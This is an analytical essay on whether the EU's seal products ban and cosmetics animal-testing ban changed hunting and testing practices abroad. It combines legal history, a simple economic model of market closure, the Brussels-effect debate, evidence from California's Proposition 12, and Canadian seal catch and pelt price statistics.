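# Whether import bans motivated by animal cruelty changed production practices abroad

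## The two bans and the practices they were aimed at

The European Union (EU) has closed its market to two kinds of goods because of what their production does to animals. One law, in force since 2009, bars the products of commercial seal hunts. Another, phased in fully by March 2013, bars cosmetics whose makers rely on animal tests. Much of the conduct behind both laws takes place outside the EU. Canada has the largest commercial seal hunt, and for years China required animal tests before foreign companies could sell cosmetics there. The EU cannot legislate for Canadian hunters or Chinese regulators, but it can apply market-access pressure by making the right to sell in the EU depend on how a product was made. Whether this pressure changed practices abroad may also be relevant to AI policy, since a government could apply it to the way foreign companies train AI systems.

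### The Canadian hunt

Canada's commercial hunt takes place off the east coast in spring, on and around the sea ice where harp seals give birth. *EU ban looms over seal products* (2009), a news report on the European vote, called it the biggest such hunt in the world, at about 300,000 animals a year. The hunters are fishermen who earn part of their living from sealing. Spillmann (2009) reported for the news agency AFP that the Canadian government put their number at about 6,000. They take mainly beaters, which are young harp seals that have shed the white fur of the newborn. A 1983 directive had already taken the newborns, or whitecoats, off the European market. The hunters sell mainly the skin, for coats and boots, and the blubber, which processors turn into oil for products such as omega-3 capsules. There is a smaller trade in meat. The hunters kill with rifles, clubs and the hakapik, a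 long-handled tool with a hammer head and a spike. Campaigners objected most to the clubbing.

It was hard to establish how cruel the killing was in practice. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the EU's food safety agency concluded in December 2007 that hunters can kill seals quickly and without avoidable pain, but do not always do so. The agency had little peer-reviewed data and could assess the risks only qualitatively. Its conclusion later served as an argument for two quite different laws.

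### The seal products ban

The European Parliament called for a European ban on seal products in September 2006, with an exemption for traditional Inuit hunting. Pressure also grew as member states acted individually. Belgium passed a ban in March 2007, the Netherlands acted against harp and hooded seal products that July, and Germany was preparing a law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, held a public consultation that drew 73,153 responses from 160 countries. Most respondents opposed the hunts. The Commission published its proposal in July 2008.

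On 5 May 2009, Parliament approved a compromise text it had negotiated with the Council, which represents the national governments. The vote was 550 to 49, with 41 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Trade in seal products* (2009). The two bodies adopted the act on 16 September 2009. It entered into force on 20 November, but the restriction on sales applied only from 20 August 2010, according to the European Parliament's account of the final act.

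The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) generally bans products made from any species of seal, sea lion or walrus from the EU market, whether they come from abroad or from inside the EU. The main exception, the Inuit exception, allows products from hunts that Inuit and other indigenous communities have traditionally conducted and that contribute to their subsistence. Travellers may also bring in items for personal use. The original law also let hunters who culled seals to manage fish stocks and other marine resources sell the by-products, provided they made no profit.

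Canada and Norway challenged the law at the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), the WTO found in 2013 that the Inuit and marine-management exceptions put Canadian and Norwegian goods at a disadvantage against those from Greenland and from within the EU. At that point, only Greenland had applied for recognition of a body that could certify Inuit products. The EU corrected the discrimination in October 2015 by removing the marine-management exception and tightening the Inuit one. An indigenous hunt must now also show due regard for animal welfare and must not be primarily commercial, and each product needs a certificate from a recognised body. Canada's commercial sealers gained no access to the EU market as a result of the case.

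Trade under the Inuit exception is small. The European Commission found that only two member states reported any for 2019 to 2022: Denmark, with about €1.1 million of goods, and Estonia, with about €1,600, all from Greenland. Three countries sent no report. Certifying bodies in two Canadian territories, Nunavut and the Northwest Territories, are also recognised, but no member state reported Canadian goods under the exception. The law also leaves a gap for commercial trade, because it does not stop companies from importing sealskins, processing them and exporting the result. An Estonian shoe manufacturer imported between roughly 1,700 and 2,400 tanned skins a year from Canada and Norway this way.

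The EU has since begun a formal review of the law, which it calls a fitness check. The review was still under way in April 2026, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens ties with European Union during Brussels trip* (2026). Seals, Stigma and Survival, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, has described the final report as delayed.

### The cosmetics ban

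The EU phased in its cosmetics ban under a 2003 directive. From September 2004, companies could no longer test finished cosmetics on animals inside the EU. In March 2009, the EU extended the testing ban to ingredients and banned the sale of cosmetics if companies had used new animal tests, anywhere in the world, to meet its safety rules. The sales ban at first exempted tests for three effects that scientists could not yet assess well without animals: harm from repeated doses, harm to reproduction, and the way a substance moves through the body. The EU ended these exemptions on 11 March 2013, although alternatives to animal tests were still missing for some of the effects.

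In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice settled what "relying" on animal tests means. It held that the sales ban can apply to ingredients that a company tested on animals outside the EU to meet another country's rules, but only if the company uses the results to prove that the product is safe for the EU market.

At the time, China generally required foreign shampoos and lipsticks to be tested on animals, at a laboratory its authorities chose, before they could be sold. A company that wanted to sell in both China and Europe therefore had to accept animal tests for the Chinese market and keep the results out of its European safety file.

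### Whether a producer can escape the ban

Both laws close a market on animal welfare grounds, but only one is conditional. Producers can escape a conditional ban by changing their methods, whereas an unconditional ban applies whatever method they use.

Whether the cosmetics ban applies to a product depends on how the company establishes its safety, so the same lipstick could be allowed or banned. The company may sell it in the EU if it relies on existing data, cell cultures or computer models, but not if it relies on new animal tests.

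The EU ban on seal products applies to commercial sealers however they hunt. A sealer who replaces the club with a rifle, takes a training course and invites inspectors aboard still cannot sell seal products in the EU. He cannot use the Inuit exception either, because it depends on who hunts and for what purpose. Since 2015 the exception has also included a welfare condition, but this applies only to hunts that already qualify as indigenous.

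The European Commission originally proposed a conditional ban in 2008. It would have allowed seal products from any country whose law effectively ensured that seals were killed and skinned without avoidable suffering, provided that the authorities enforced the law and a certification scheme tracked the products. An annex listed ten criteria. For example, the country's rules would have had to specify which weapons hunters could use on pups and which on adults, and require hunters to check that a seal was irreversibly unconscious before bleeding it, and to bleed it before moving on to the next. The criteria also required training, independent monitoring of the hunt, access for outside observers, and systematic records of violations and how the authorities responded. The Commission explicitly said it wanted to give sealing countries an incentive to improve their legislation and practice.

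That incentive would have worked mainly on governments. Countries were to apply for exemptions, and the Commission left open whether anyone else could ever apply, so a careful hunter would have remained shut out if his government was lax. The cosmetics ban gives the incentive to companies, which can meet its condition for a given product without waiting for a foreign parliament to act.

Parliament and the Council dropped the conditional design. In the preamble to the final regulation, the European Union conceded that humane killing might be possible but argued that nobody could consistently verify hunters' compliance in the conditions of a seal hunt. It also rejected labelling. The argument about verification has some force, because a seal hunt involves many small crews scattered over moving ice. But without the conditional design, access to the European market no longer gave sealers a reason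 to kill more humanely.

### What the EU said it was trying to do

The declared purpose of the seal products ban was largely domestic. Some member states had banned seal products or were about to, while others had not, and the European Union described these differences as barriers to trade within its own market that a common rule would remove. The rule was also to take full account of animal welfare and reassure citizens who did not want to find such products in the shops. On the day of the parliamentary vote, the European Commission (2009) said the aim was to keep products of commercial seal hunts off the European market. The moral element became more prominent after the WTO case, when the European Union's *Regulation 2015/1775* (2015) explained the original ban as a response to "public moral concerns" about the killing of seals and the presence of the resulting products on the market.

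The law put harmonisation first for a legal reason. The European Commission acknowledged in 2008 that the EU had no specific treaty power to legislate on ethics as such. The treaty did allow the EU to remove differences between national laws that obstruct trade, and ethical considerations could shape a rule made on that basis. The stated purpose may therefore not fully explain why people voted for the law.

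Some of them expected more. When the Commission's proposal came out, the British trade minister Gareth Thomas said in a statement carried by Scoop's *Plans Presented To Ban Seal Fur Trade In Europe* that an EU measure was "the best way we can help to end" cruel seal hunting around the world. Zuzana Roithová, a Czech member, told the European Parliament (2009) after the vote that it sent a clear signal that the Canadian government would have to change its methods. Her expectation was odd, because no change of method would reopen the market under the law she had just supported.

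One passage of the regulation does address hunting abroad. The European Union wrote that because citizens object to the killing of seals as such, it was also necessary to reduce the demand that drives commercial hunting. If the hunt had continued at full size by selling to other markets, that would count against the law on this point. But the passage covers only the amount of hunting, not how hunters kill.

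The 2003 cosmetics directive was also based on the power to harmonise the internal market. Its preamble stated the aim of abolishing animal experiments for cosmetics and making the ban effective within the member states' territory, again in response to a moral objection at home. Separately from the market ban, the legislators asked the Commission to negotiate recognition of non-animal methods in other countries, so that authorities there would not repeat the tests on animals.

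Either law could therefore achieve its aims without changing practice abroad. Even if every Canadian hunter and every Chinese laboratory carried on as before, a ban could still give the EU a single set of rules and keep goods its citizens find repugnant out of their shops. Whether the bans changed practice abroad is a separate question, and it is the one that matters to anyone considering market access as a way to influence foreign producers.

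### Four outcomes, and the problem of cause

"Did the ban work abroad?" is still too coarse, because it runs together four things that can happen to a foreign producer's output.

An import ban may reduce production. Hunters who lose a market may stop hunting, so fewer seals die, but the seals that the remaining hunters kill may suffer just as much as before.

An import ban may lead producers abroad to change their methods. Sealers might stop using clubs, or a cosmetics company might replace a rabbit test with a cell-culture test. But a company may make such a change only for the EU, selling a separate version there with ingredients and safety data that meet EU rules, and go on as before everywhere else.

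The foreign law may change, as it would if Canada rewrote its sealing regulations or China stopped requiring animal tests. A new law does not always change practice. The Commission's 2008 proposal treated the two separately, calling for adequate legislation and for proof that the authorities enforced it. Practice can also change without a new law, when companies abandon a method that their government still permits.

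Producers may instead divert the same goods to another market. Diversion alone does not change how the goods are made or how the animals are treated. Trade routes can also shift. The European Commission expected that some of the Canadian trade passing through Germany and Finland might move to Norway if the EU also banned transit.

A single ban can have several of these effects at once. A hunt might shrink by a third and divert most of its remaining products to other markets without changing its methods. One observer would then call the ban a success and another would call it futile, both with good figures. One effect can also prevent another, since a hunt that closes can't improve its methods.

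The effect of a ban is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, which is called the counterfactual. For example, a hypothetical hunt might land 100 skins in the year before a ban and 60 in the year after. If fashion was turning against fur and the hunt would have landed 70 skins anyway, the ban reduced the catch by 10. If it would have landed 60 anyway, the ban had no effect. If demand elsewhere was growing and the hunt would otherwise have landed 130, the ban reduced the catch by 70. All three cases fit the same two figures, so a fall in the catch after a ban does not show how large the ban's effect was.

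It is unclear when the period before the seal ban ends. Fur buyers could see a ban coming from Parliament's request in 2006 or the Belgian law of 2007, and a trader who expects to be unable to sell a coat in two years may stop buying skins now. A fall in 2008 might therefore be partly due to a law that did not apply until August 2010, or it might have nothing to do with Europe. The cosmetics case is hard to judge because China relaxed its requirement in 2021, eight years after the EU completed its ban, and much else changed in Chinese regulation and the cosmetics trade in between. Judging the bans' effects requires independent evidence of what would have happened without them, such as a comparable hunt that the ban did not affect, a trend already visible before anyone expected a ban, or testimony from the decision-makers about their reasons.

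## What economic theory predicts when a market closes

A ban removes buyers, which lowers the price. The effect on production depends on how producers respond to the lower price and how much more buyers elsewhere will take at that price. Suppose, for illustration, that the EU buys 30% of the world's sealskins and then closes its market. Hunters have more skins than the remaining buyers want at the old price, so the price falls. Some hunters then go out less, and some buyers in other countries buy more, until the number of skins supplied matches the number demanded.

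### Price and quantity

Three numbers are enough to work out where the price settles. The share of world demand that the ban removes is s. The supply elasticity is e: if the price drops by 1%, producers cut their output by about e percent. The demand elasticity elsewhere is d: if the price drops by 1%, buyers in the open markets take about d percent more. Set the old price and the old quantity both at 1. At a new price P, producers supply P^e, and the open markets buy (1 − s) × P^(−d). The two must be equal, which gives:

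new price = (1 − s)^(1/(e + d))

new quantity = (1 − s)^(e/(e + d))

With s = 0.3, the result depends heavily on the elasticities. The table gives price, quantity and revenue as percentages of their pre-ban levels. The last column gives extra sales in other markets as a share of sales lost in the EU.

| e | d | Price | Quantity | Revenue | Lost sales diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 70% | 46% |
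| 1 | 4 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 65% | 17% |

In the first row, hunters lose 30% of demand but only 16% of sales, because buyers elsewhere take nearly half of the skins the EU no longer buys. Revenue, which for sealers is the landed value, falls further than either price or quantity because hunters sell fewer skins and get less for each. The second row describes a product with close substitutes, where a small discount wins many new customers. Sealskin might be such a product if coat makers readily swap it for fox or mink. Diversion then replaces most of the lost sales. In the third row, buyers elsewhere want few extra skins even at a discount, and hunters have other work available, so the catch falls by a quarter. It would fall by the full 30% only if d were zero.

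These equations do not include the killing method, so an unconditional ban lowers the price of a skin by the same amount whether the seal died instantly or slowly. The ban also leaves hunters with somewhat less money for better rifles or training.

### What the model leaves out

In practice, supply can fall abruptly as the price drops. A sealing crew pays for fuel and ammunition before it lands any skins, so a trip loses money below a break-even price. If most crews have similar costs, a small drop to just below that price can keep most of the fleet in harbour.

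The model also assumes that demand elsewhere stays the same, but a ban may convince buyers or governments there that the product is shameful. If buyers in the open markets then want 20% less at any given price, the 0.7 in the formula becomes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and in the first row price and quantity drop to 75% instead of 84%. That extra fall is an effect of the ban if the ban spread the stigma, but not if the campaign that persuaded the EU would have persuaded the other countries anyway.

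Subsidies to hunters or processors have the opposite effect on output. They keep the catch above what the market price would support, and the extra skins lower that price further.

The model also leaves out timing. Buyers may cut their orders before a ban starts, and producers may put off adapting because they doubt the ban will last. Such delays happened with California's Proposition 12, a 2018 ballot measure that bars the sale of pork from farms that confine sows too tightly. Sumner and Lee (2024), in *The Regulatory Path of Proposition 12*, found that years of legal uncertainty delayed investment and the supply of compliant pork. The WTO challenge to the seal products ban could have made sealers and traders wait too.

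An exemption can cancel a ban's effect. The EU still admits Greenlandic sealskins under the Inuit exception. If Greenland had enough to meet European demand, European buyers could switch to Greenland, and Canadian hunters could supply Greenland's former customers. The world price and the total catch might then hardly change.

### Change everywhere, make a separate version, or leave

Under a conditional ban, a producer can adopt the approved method for everything it sells, adopt it only for goods bound for the EU, or give up the EU market.

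Let A be the yearly profit a company makes on its EU sales with the old method, and R the profit it could make by diverting those goods elsewhere. The new method costs F a year in equipment and training, plus c for every unit. The company sells n units in the EU and N units in other markets. Keeping two versions apart, with separate storage, labels and records, costs G a year. Leaving aside the profit that the company already makes outside the EU with the old method, which is common to all three options, it earns:

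- A − F − c(n + N) if it changes everywhere;
- A − F − cn − G if it makes a separate version;
- R if it leaves.

Changing all production is better than making a separate version when G is larger than cN, meaning that keeping the versions apart costs more than using the new method on goods that don't need it. The better of these two options must also beat R.

For example, let A = 100, R = 20, F = 10, c = 0.1, n = 100 and N = 300. If separation costs 50, the company earns 50 by changing everywhere, 30 by making a separate version and 20 by leaving. If separation costs only 5, making a separate version earns 75 and is the best choice. If separation costs 50 but the European profit A is only 60, changing everywhere earns 10 and making a separate version loses 10, so the company does best by leaving, which still earns 20.

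The European profit A makes leaving less attractive, but it doesn't affect the choice between using the new method only for Europe and using it everywhere. A company may therefore comply for the goods it sells in a rich market without changing anything else it makes. Whether it changes the rest depends on the cost of separation and on c, the cost of using the new method where no law demands it. This second cost is high if the rule makes the product worse. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of Google having to publish its whole search model. Website owners could then game the rankings, and Google might keep separate algorithms for the EU and elsewhere. But c can be negative if the new method is cheaper once installed or if customers elsewhere will pay extra for it. The company then has no reason to keep the old method anywhere.

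These predictions assume that a company is free to choose its methods. If another country requires the old method, as China did with animal testing for imported cosmetics, the company cannot abandon that method everywhere and still sell there.

### The Brussels effect and its critics

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, built a theory of European influence around the case in which changing everywhere wins. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that EU rules can become global practice through the market, without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out five conditions for this:

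1. The EU market must be large compared with the exporters' other outlets.
2. The EU must have the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
3. It must want stricter rules than other countries have.
4. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as a consumer market, as opposed to capital.
5. Production must be non-divisible, meaning that companies cannot keep different standards for different markets, or cannot do so profitably.

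The first four conditions only ensure that companies comply with the rule for what they sell in the EU. The fifth leads them to follow it for what they sell elsewhere too, and corresponds to G being larger than cN.

Production can be non-divisible for legal, technical or economic reasons. When the EU blocked the merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, it could not go ahead anywhere, even though the American authorities had cleared it, because companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The economic reason is usually that a single production line costs less. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to meet the EU's chemicals law, according to Bradford, and Estée Lauder uses one safety standard for 95% of its production.

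A rule about animal treatment differs from a rule about lipstick ingredients because following it may not change the finished product. Bradford disputes earlier scholars' view that this kind of market influence hardly reaches rules on production methods. Her best evidence is genetically modified crops. American farmers who want to sell unmodified crops to Europe have to keep them separate from the field to the ship, and some find it easier to grow only varieties that the EU has approved. But she also gives labour standards as a clear case of divisible production, because a company can follow European rules on pay and hours in Europe and local rules elsewhere. Animal welfare could resemble either case, depending on how hard it is to keep compliant and non-compliant goods apart.

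The 2016 court ruling on the cosmetics ban made it cheap for companies to comply with the ban in Europe while still testing on animals for other markets. If a test anywhere had disqualified an ingredient from the EU, a company could not have used the same ingredient for both Europe and a country that required animal tests on it. Under the ruling, a company could sell the same product in both places, with a separate safety file for each.

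Bradford also describes a second step, in which foreign law changes. Exporters that have already adapted to the EU's rule lobby their governments to impose it on domestic competitors that have not borne the cost.

The main criticism of the theory is that the evidence for it has been mostly examples. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) tested it on privacy law, where many expected the effect to be strong. The study tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019, a period that included the start of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Google and Facebook had extended their new policies to users everywhere. But most American services that changed their policies to meet the European rules limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans, and only a small minority complied worldwide. The study measured what companies promised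 in their published policies, which is an imperfect guide to what they do with data.

*The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* reported a different result in 2021. Whether a visitor saw a cookie notice depended largely on the website's domain ending rather than the visitor's location, which suggests that sites applied the same rules to everyone. But .com sites treated visitors from inside and outside the EU differently. The two findings may be compatible, since it is cheaper to show all visitors the same banner than to extend the same rights to them.

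Frankenreiter also objects that a company may comply worldwide for reasons unrelated to the cost of treating markets separately, such as attracting customers who will pay for higher standards or advertising its virtue. This matters for cosmetics because brands can put "not tested on animals" on their labels. If a company stops testing everywhere to please shoppers at home, the EU's ban may have had little effect on that decision.

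Companies may also leave the market, fully or partly. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* points to growing evidence that technology firms will withhold new services from Europe or offer degraded versions there.

### What happened with Californian pork

The closest economic study of a cruelty-based market rule examines California's Proposition 12, which requires that uncooked cuts of pork sold in the state come from pigs whose mothers each had at least 24 square feet of floor space. California has less than 0.1% of North America's breeding pigs, so almost all the farms that might change are outside the state, much as they would be under an import ban.

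Lee, Sexton and Sumner (2022), in *The Economics of Regulations Limiting Farming Practices for Products Sold within Jurisdiction*, modelled how hog farms would respond to California's rules. In their model, a farm converts if the extra price for compliant hogs at least covers its conversion cost, so the farms closest to compliance convert first. About 30% of sows already lived in group pens, with about 20 square feet each, while the rest were in stalls with about 14. California buys only 8 or 9% of the hogs, so farms with group pens could supply all of them by giving each sow some more space, at a cost of about $5 per pig.

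In the simulation, 8.3% of hogs go to California, prices elsewhere barely change, and hardly any sows leave the stalls. About 630,000 sows gain four square feet each, which raises the total floor space for sows by 1.9%. California's consumers lose about $298 million a year. Lee, Sexton and Sumner (2023) later published a version of the study in the journal *Agricultural Economics*.

The result about stalls follows partly from Lee and colleagues' assumption that farms with stalls supply the ordinary market. The assumption is reasonable, since those farms face higher conversion costs and California doesn't need their pigs. It would fail for a jurisdiction that bought half of North America's pork, because there would soon be no more group-housed herds to draw on.

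The same figures show why producers may separate even when separation is expensive. Slaughterhouses spend about $15 per compliant hog to keep it and its meat apart, three times what the farm spends on converting, and further handling adds five cents a pound. Separation (G) therefore costs roughly $270 million a year for California's whole supply. There are so many other hogs that converting them all (cN) would cost more than $750 million at $5 each, and still more for farms with stalls.

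Later market data fit the predicted pattern but not the predicted amounts. *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examined the two years after full enforcement began in January 2024. Compliant pork averaged only 5.3% of reported wholesale volume. The gap between Californian and other American retail prices widened by about 73 cents a pound, whereas the simulation predicted a rise of 24 cents for covered cuts. California's share of the country's pork purchases fell from 8.5% to 7.1%. The relative price of sausage, which the law exempts, did not change, so the law is a more likely cause than a general rise in Californian food prices. These figures cover sales and prices, not how farms house their sows.

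Diversion can also weaken a conditional ban, because goods that already comply, or nearly comply, go to the strict market and the rest go elsewhere. Still, research on an earlier Californian law about space for laying hens, which Lee and colleagues review, found modest effects outside the state.

### Predictions for seals and cosmetics

If the EU ban on seal products worked by removing demand, the price of skins and the catch should have fallen together. A smaller catch with a steady or rising price would suggest a supply problem, such as poor ice or a lower quota. If sellers diverted skins to other markets, exports to countries outside the EU should have grown. If those exports shrank as well, either stigma had spread or demand was falling for other reasons, and price and catch figures alone would not be enough to determine which.

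Greenland offers a further test because its skins could still enter the EU. If the ban, rather than weak demand, kept Europeans from buying sealskin, Greenlandic skins should have held their value better than Canadian ones. If both lost value equally, a general decline in demand would explain the loss better than the ban.

Only the Commission's 2008 proposal, which made market access conditional on killing methods, gave Canada a reason to improve them. Any improvement that came from European pressure should therefore have occurred mostly in the months before Parliament and the Council dropped that condition.

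For cosmetics, the theory predicts that most companies with large sales in both markets would keep two safety files and accept Chinese tests well after March 2013. The companies that refused should mainly be those with little to lose in China or with a brand built on avoiding animal tests. If European pressure helped change Chinese law, there should also be signs of Bradford's second step, in which companies that had paid to adapt to the EU's rule, including Chinese exporters, asked Beijing to accept the same methods.

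## Seal catches and pelt prices in the official statistics

Canadian hunters took 355,000 harp seals in 2006, 77,000 in 2009 and 31,000 in 2024. Most of the decline came before August 2010, when the EU's ban on seal products began to apply.

The table's counts of harp seals taken, rounded to the nearest thousand, come from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Statistics on the seal harvest*. Lafrance (2017) compiled the figures for pelts landed and landed value in *Canada's Seal Harvest*, written for the Library of Parliament, using data from the same department. The last column divides the landed value by the number of pelts. Amounts here and below are in Canadian dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

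| Year | Harp seals taken | Pelts landed | Landed value ($ million) | Value per pelt ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 366,000 | 319,885 | 14.9 | 46 |
| 2005 | 324,000 | 290,242 | 16.3 | 56 |
| 2006 | 355,000 | 297,252 | 30.1 | 101 |
| 2007 | 225,000 | 223,641 | 11.7 | 52 |
| 2008 | 218,000 | 215,440 | 6.8 | 31 |
| 2009 | 77,000 | 53,531 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 2010 | 69,000 | 67,007 | 1.3 | 19 |
| 2011 | 38,000 | 37,918 | 0.7 | 17 |
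| 2012 | 71,000 | 67,567 | 1.5 | 23 |
| 2013 | 98,000 | 95,221 | 2.6 | 28 |
| 2014 | 60,000 | 59,486 | 1.7 | 28 |
| 2015 | 35,000 | 35,842 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 2016 | 68,000 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 82,000 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 61,000 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 33,000 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 2,000 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 30,000 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 32,000 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 43,000 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 31,000 | – | – | – |

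The department's count ends with 2024 and Lafrance's figures with 2015. The season did not open in 2020 because of the pandemic, so that year can't be used to judge the market.

According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2011-2015 Integrated Fisheries Management Plan for Atlantic Seals*, hunters landed between 120,000 and 200,000 harp seals a year from 1972 to 1982. Europe then closed its market to whitecoats, and the catch averaged 52,000 a year from 1983 to 1995. From 2021 to 2024, it averaged 34,000.

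### Why the official counts differ

The number of pelts landed was within about 5% of the number of seals taken in 2007, 2008 and every year from 2010 to 2015. It was between 10% and 31% lower from 2004 to 2006 and in 2009.

Part of the gap may arise because one series counts animals and the other counts skins that hunters brought ashore. Someone with a personal-use licence can keep up to six seals, and a commercial sealer might land the meat but leave a skin that is hardly worth selling. Sealers could have left skins behind in 2009, when skins were very cheap and they landed 144 tonnes of meat, more than in any other year in Lafrance's table except 2004.

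Lafrance's figures for 2006 are lower than those of Fisheries and Oceans Canada, and a difference in definition does not explain the gap. The department's management plan counts 348,000 pelts for that year, about 51,000 more than Lafrance and close to the 355,000 seals taken. The plan puts the landed value at $34.3 million, of which $33.9 million was for pelts, and the department's *The importance of the seal harvest* gives $34.1 million, while Lafrance gives $30.1 million. The difference of about $4 million works out at roughly $80 for each missing pelt, which is not far from the going price. Lafrance's figures therefore probably leave out some actual sales, both the pelts and the money paid for them.

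Neither the department nor Lafrance explains the gap. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warns on its *Seafisheries landings dashboard* that it may revise landings later and that it withholds some entries for confidentiality. Either practice could produce such a gap. Early figures can also be too high. The management plan gives a preliminary count of 91,000 pelts for 2009, which can hardly be right if hunters took only 77,000 seals.

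The size of the 2009 collapse depends on the series used. Compared with 2008, the catch fell by 65% on the department's count of seals, by 75% on Lafrance's count of pelts and by 58% on the preliminary count. The choice of series affects the average price much less, because an omitted sale removes both a pelt and its payment. The management plan separates the value of pelts from that of meat and oil, and dividing its pelt values by its pelt counts gives $97 in 2006, $52 in 2007, $32 in 2008, $11 in 2009 and $18 in 2010. Lafrance's figures give nearly the same prices except in 2009, when the landed value includes all the meat. The true average price that year was probably below $15, since one sealer told CTV News that even top-grade pelts were selling for $14.

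### When the price fell

Between 2006 and 2008, the value per pelt fell by about 69%, from $101 to $31. The 2008 hunt ended before the Commission proposed a ban.

Pelt prices and catches did not always fall together. In 2007 the value per pelt dropped by 48% and the catch by 37%. In 2008 the value dropped by another 40%, but hunters took almost as many seals as the year before. The catch collapsed only in 2009, when the value fell by another half.

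The 2009 season was mostly over before the European Parliament voted for the ban that May. Just before the vote, CTV News reported that hunters had killed 59,500 seals, about three-quarters of the year's eventual total. Only 306 sealing enterprises from Newfoundland and Labrador had taken part, compared with 977 in 2008. A fisheries department official said he had expected low participation because everyone knew before the season that prices would be very low.

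The same report cited a government estimate that an EU ban could halve the hunt's annual value of $13 million. The $13 million figure was badly out of date. Sealers had earned about $7 million in 2008 and would earn about $1 million in 2009, so by 2009 the hunt's annual value had already fallen by more than the government estimated a ban could reduce it.

This timing does not rule out an EU effect, because buyers who expected a ban may already have cut their orders. But a good part of the drop after 2006 was the end of an unusual peak. Fisheries and Oceans Canada recorded that the price of a prime beater pelt fell from $25 to $15 during the 1999 season, and the average value in 2004 was $46. The fall to 2008 is 32% measured from 2004, compared with 69% measured from 2006.

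### The same price, a sixth of the catch

The value per pelt was $31.44 in both 2008 and 2015, but sealers landed 215,440 pelts in 2008 and 35,842 in 2015, about one-sixth as many. They landed almost no meat in either year, so meat does not distort the comparison. Inflation explains a little of the difference, because $31 bought less fuel in 2015, but it can hardly explain a drop this large, so something besides the current price must have changed.

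The quota did not cause the decline in the harp seal catch, because after 2006 the government allowed hunters to take far more seals than they wanted. Hunters exceeded the 2006 limit of 335,000. In 2008, according to the Associated Press, they took 217,857 out of a commercial quota of 275,000, and in 2009 they took little more than a quarter of what the government allowed. By 2016 the quota had risen to 400,000, but Lafrance reports that hunters landed 66,800.

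The population could also have supported a larger hunt. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northwest Atlantic Harp Seals in 2024* (2025) estimates that there were 4.4 million harp seals in 2024, down from a peak of 7.5 million in 1998. It puts the sustainable catch in Atlantic Canada for 2025 to 2029 at 113,000 to 253,000 a year. The figure is higher if hunters take mostly young seals, as the commercial hunt does. The 2024 catch was far below that range.

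The cost of a trip explains more. Frank Pinhorn of the Canadian Sealers Association told the Associated Press in 2009 that sealers would not take part for less than $35 a pelt because they would not recover their costs. That fits the collapse in catches when pelts sold for $14, but it fits 2008 less well, when the average pelt brought $31 and hunters still took 218,000 seals. The average also stayed below $35 every year from 2009 to 2015, yet some sealers went out each spring. A single break-even price is too simple, since a small boat that lands its catch every evening presumably has lower costs than a larger vessel that stays out for days. Crews also decide whether to go based on the price they expect, which may differ from what they receive.

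According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's management plan, the number of active sealers fell from 1,755 in 2009 to about 390 in 2010, and the number of active vessels fell from 540 to 106. The catch fell much less, from 77,000 seals to 69,000, so the average sealer took about 44 seals in 2009 and 177 in 2010. A drop in the number of sealers may therefore do little to reduce the catch, because those who remain may take many more seals each.

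The number of licences is an even worse guide to the size of the hunt, because most holders never go out and renew only to stay eligible in case prices recover. Before the management plan appeared, the government issued an average of about 16,000 commercial licences a year. In 2016 there were 9,710, of which fewer than 1,000 were active. In 2024, Fisheries and Oceans Canada counted about 4,160 licence holders and fewer than 500 active sealers. The fall since 2016 may mean that many holders have stopped expecting a recovery, though a freeze on new licences from 2004 would also have reduced their number.

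Buyers may also limit the catch directly. A processor with a full warehouse can pay $31 for the first few thousand skins and then stop buying. An average price covers only the pelts sold, so it does not show how many more pelts sealers could have sold at that price. The industry entered the 2009 season with about 60,000 unsold pelts from the year before, according to the Associated Press, and the management plan lists only four main processors in Atlantic Canada. Sealers still face this problem. When the season reopened in April 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Notice to Fish Harvesters* (2026) advised them to confirm that they had a market before going out.

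### How much of the trade was European

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), which accompanied its proposal, gives the estimate most favourable to the view that the EU mattered. In 2006 Canada exported raw sealskins worth $16.4 million, of which 32.3% by value went to the EU and 61.3% to Norway. Most of the rest went to China and Hong Kong.

Germany and Finland took $5.1 million of the $5.3 million that made up the EU's third, but the Commission explains that these were mainly goods in transit, with Frankfurt as the main transfer point in Germany. The EU's own trade statistics leave out such goods. They record 3,558 raw skins arriving from Canada in 2006, all for Denmark. Canada exported about 249,000 that year, so 1.4% can be shown to have entered the European market directly.

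Some Canadian skins reached the EU through Finland. Italian furriers bought skins there that Italy recorded as Finnish, although most had come from Canada. EU countries bought 9,131 raw skins from Finland in 2006. If all of them were Canadian, the EU's share of Canada's raw skin exports would rise to about 5%.

This figure is still rough because it leaves out some 7,000 tanned skins that the EU imported directly from Canada, as well as coats that manufacturers elsewhere sewed from Canadian skins and sold to Europeans. Canadian statistics show that 58.5% of tanned skins went to the EU, but that category also includes other kinds of fur. Fisheries and Oceans Canada also suggests that the European share was small. It says in its management plan that up to 90% of pelt exports were destined for Russia, most of them by way of Norway.

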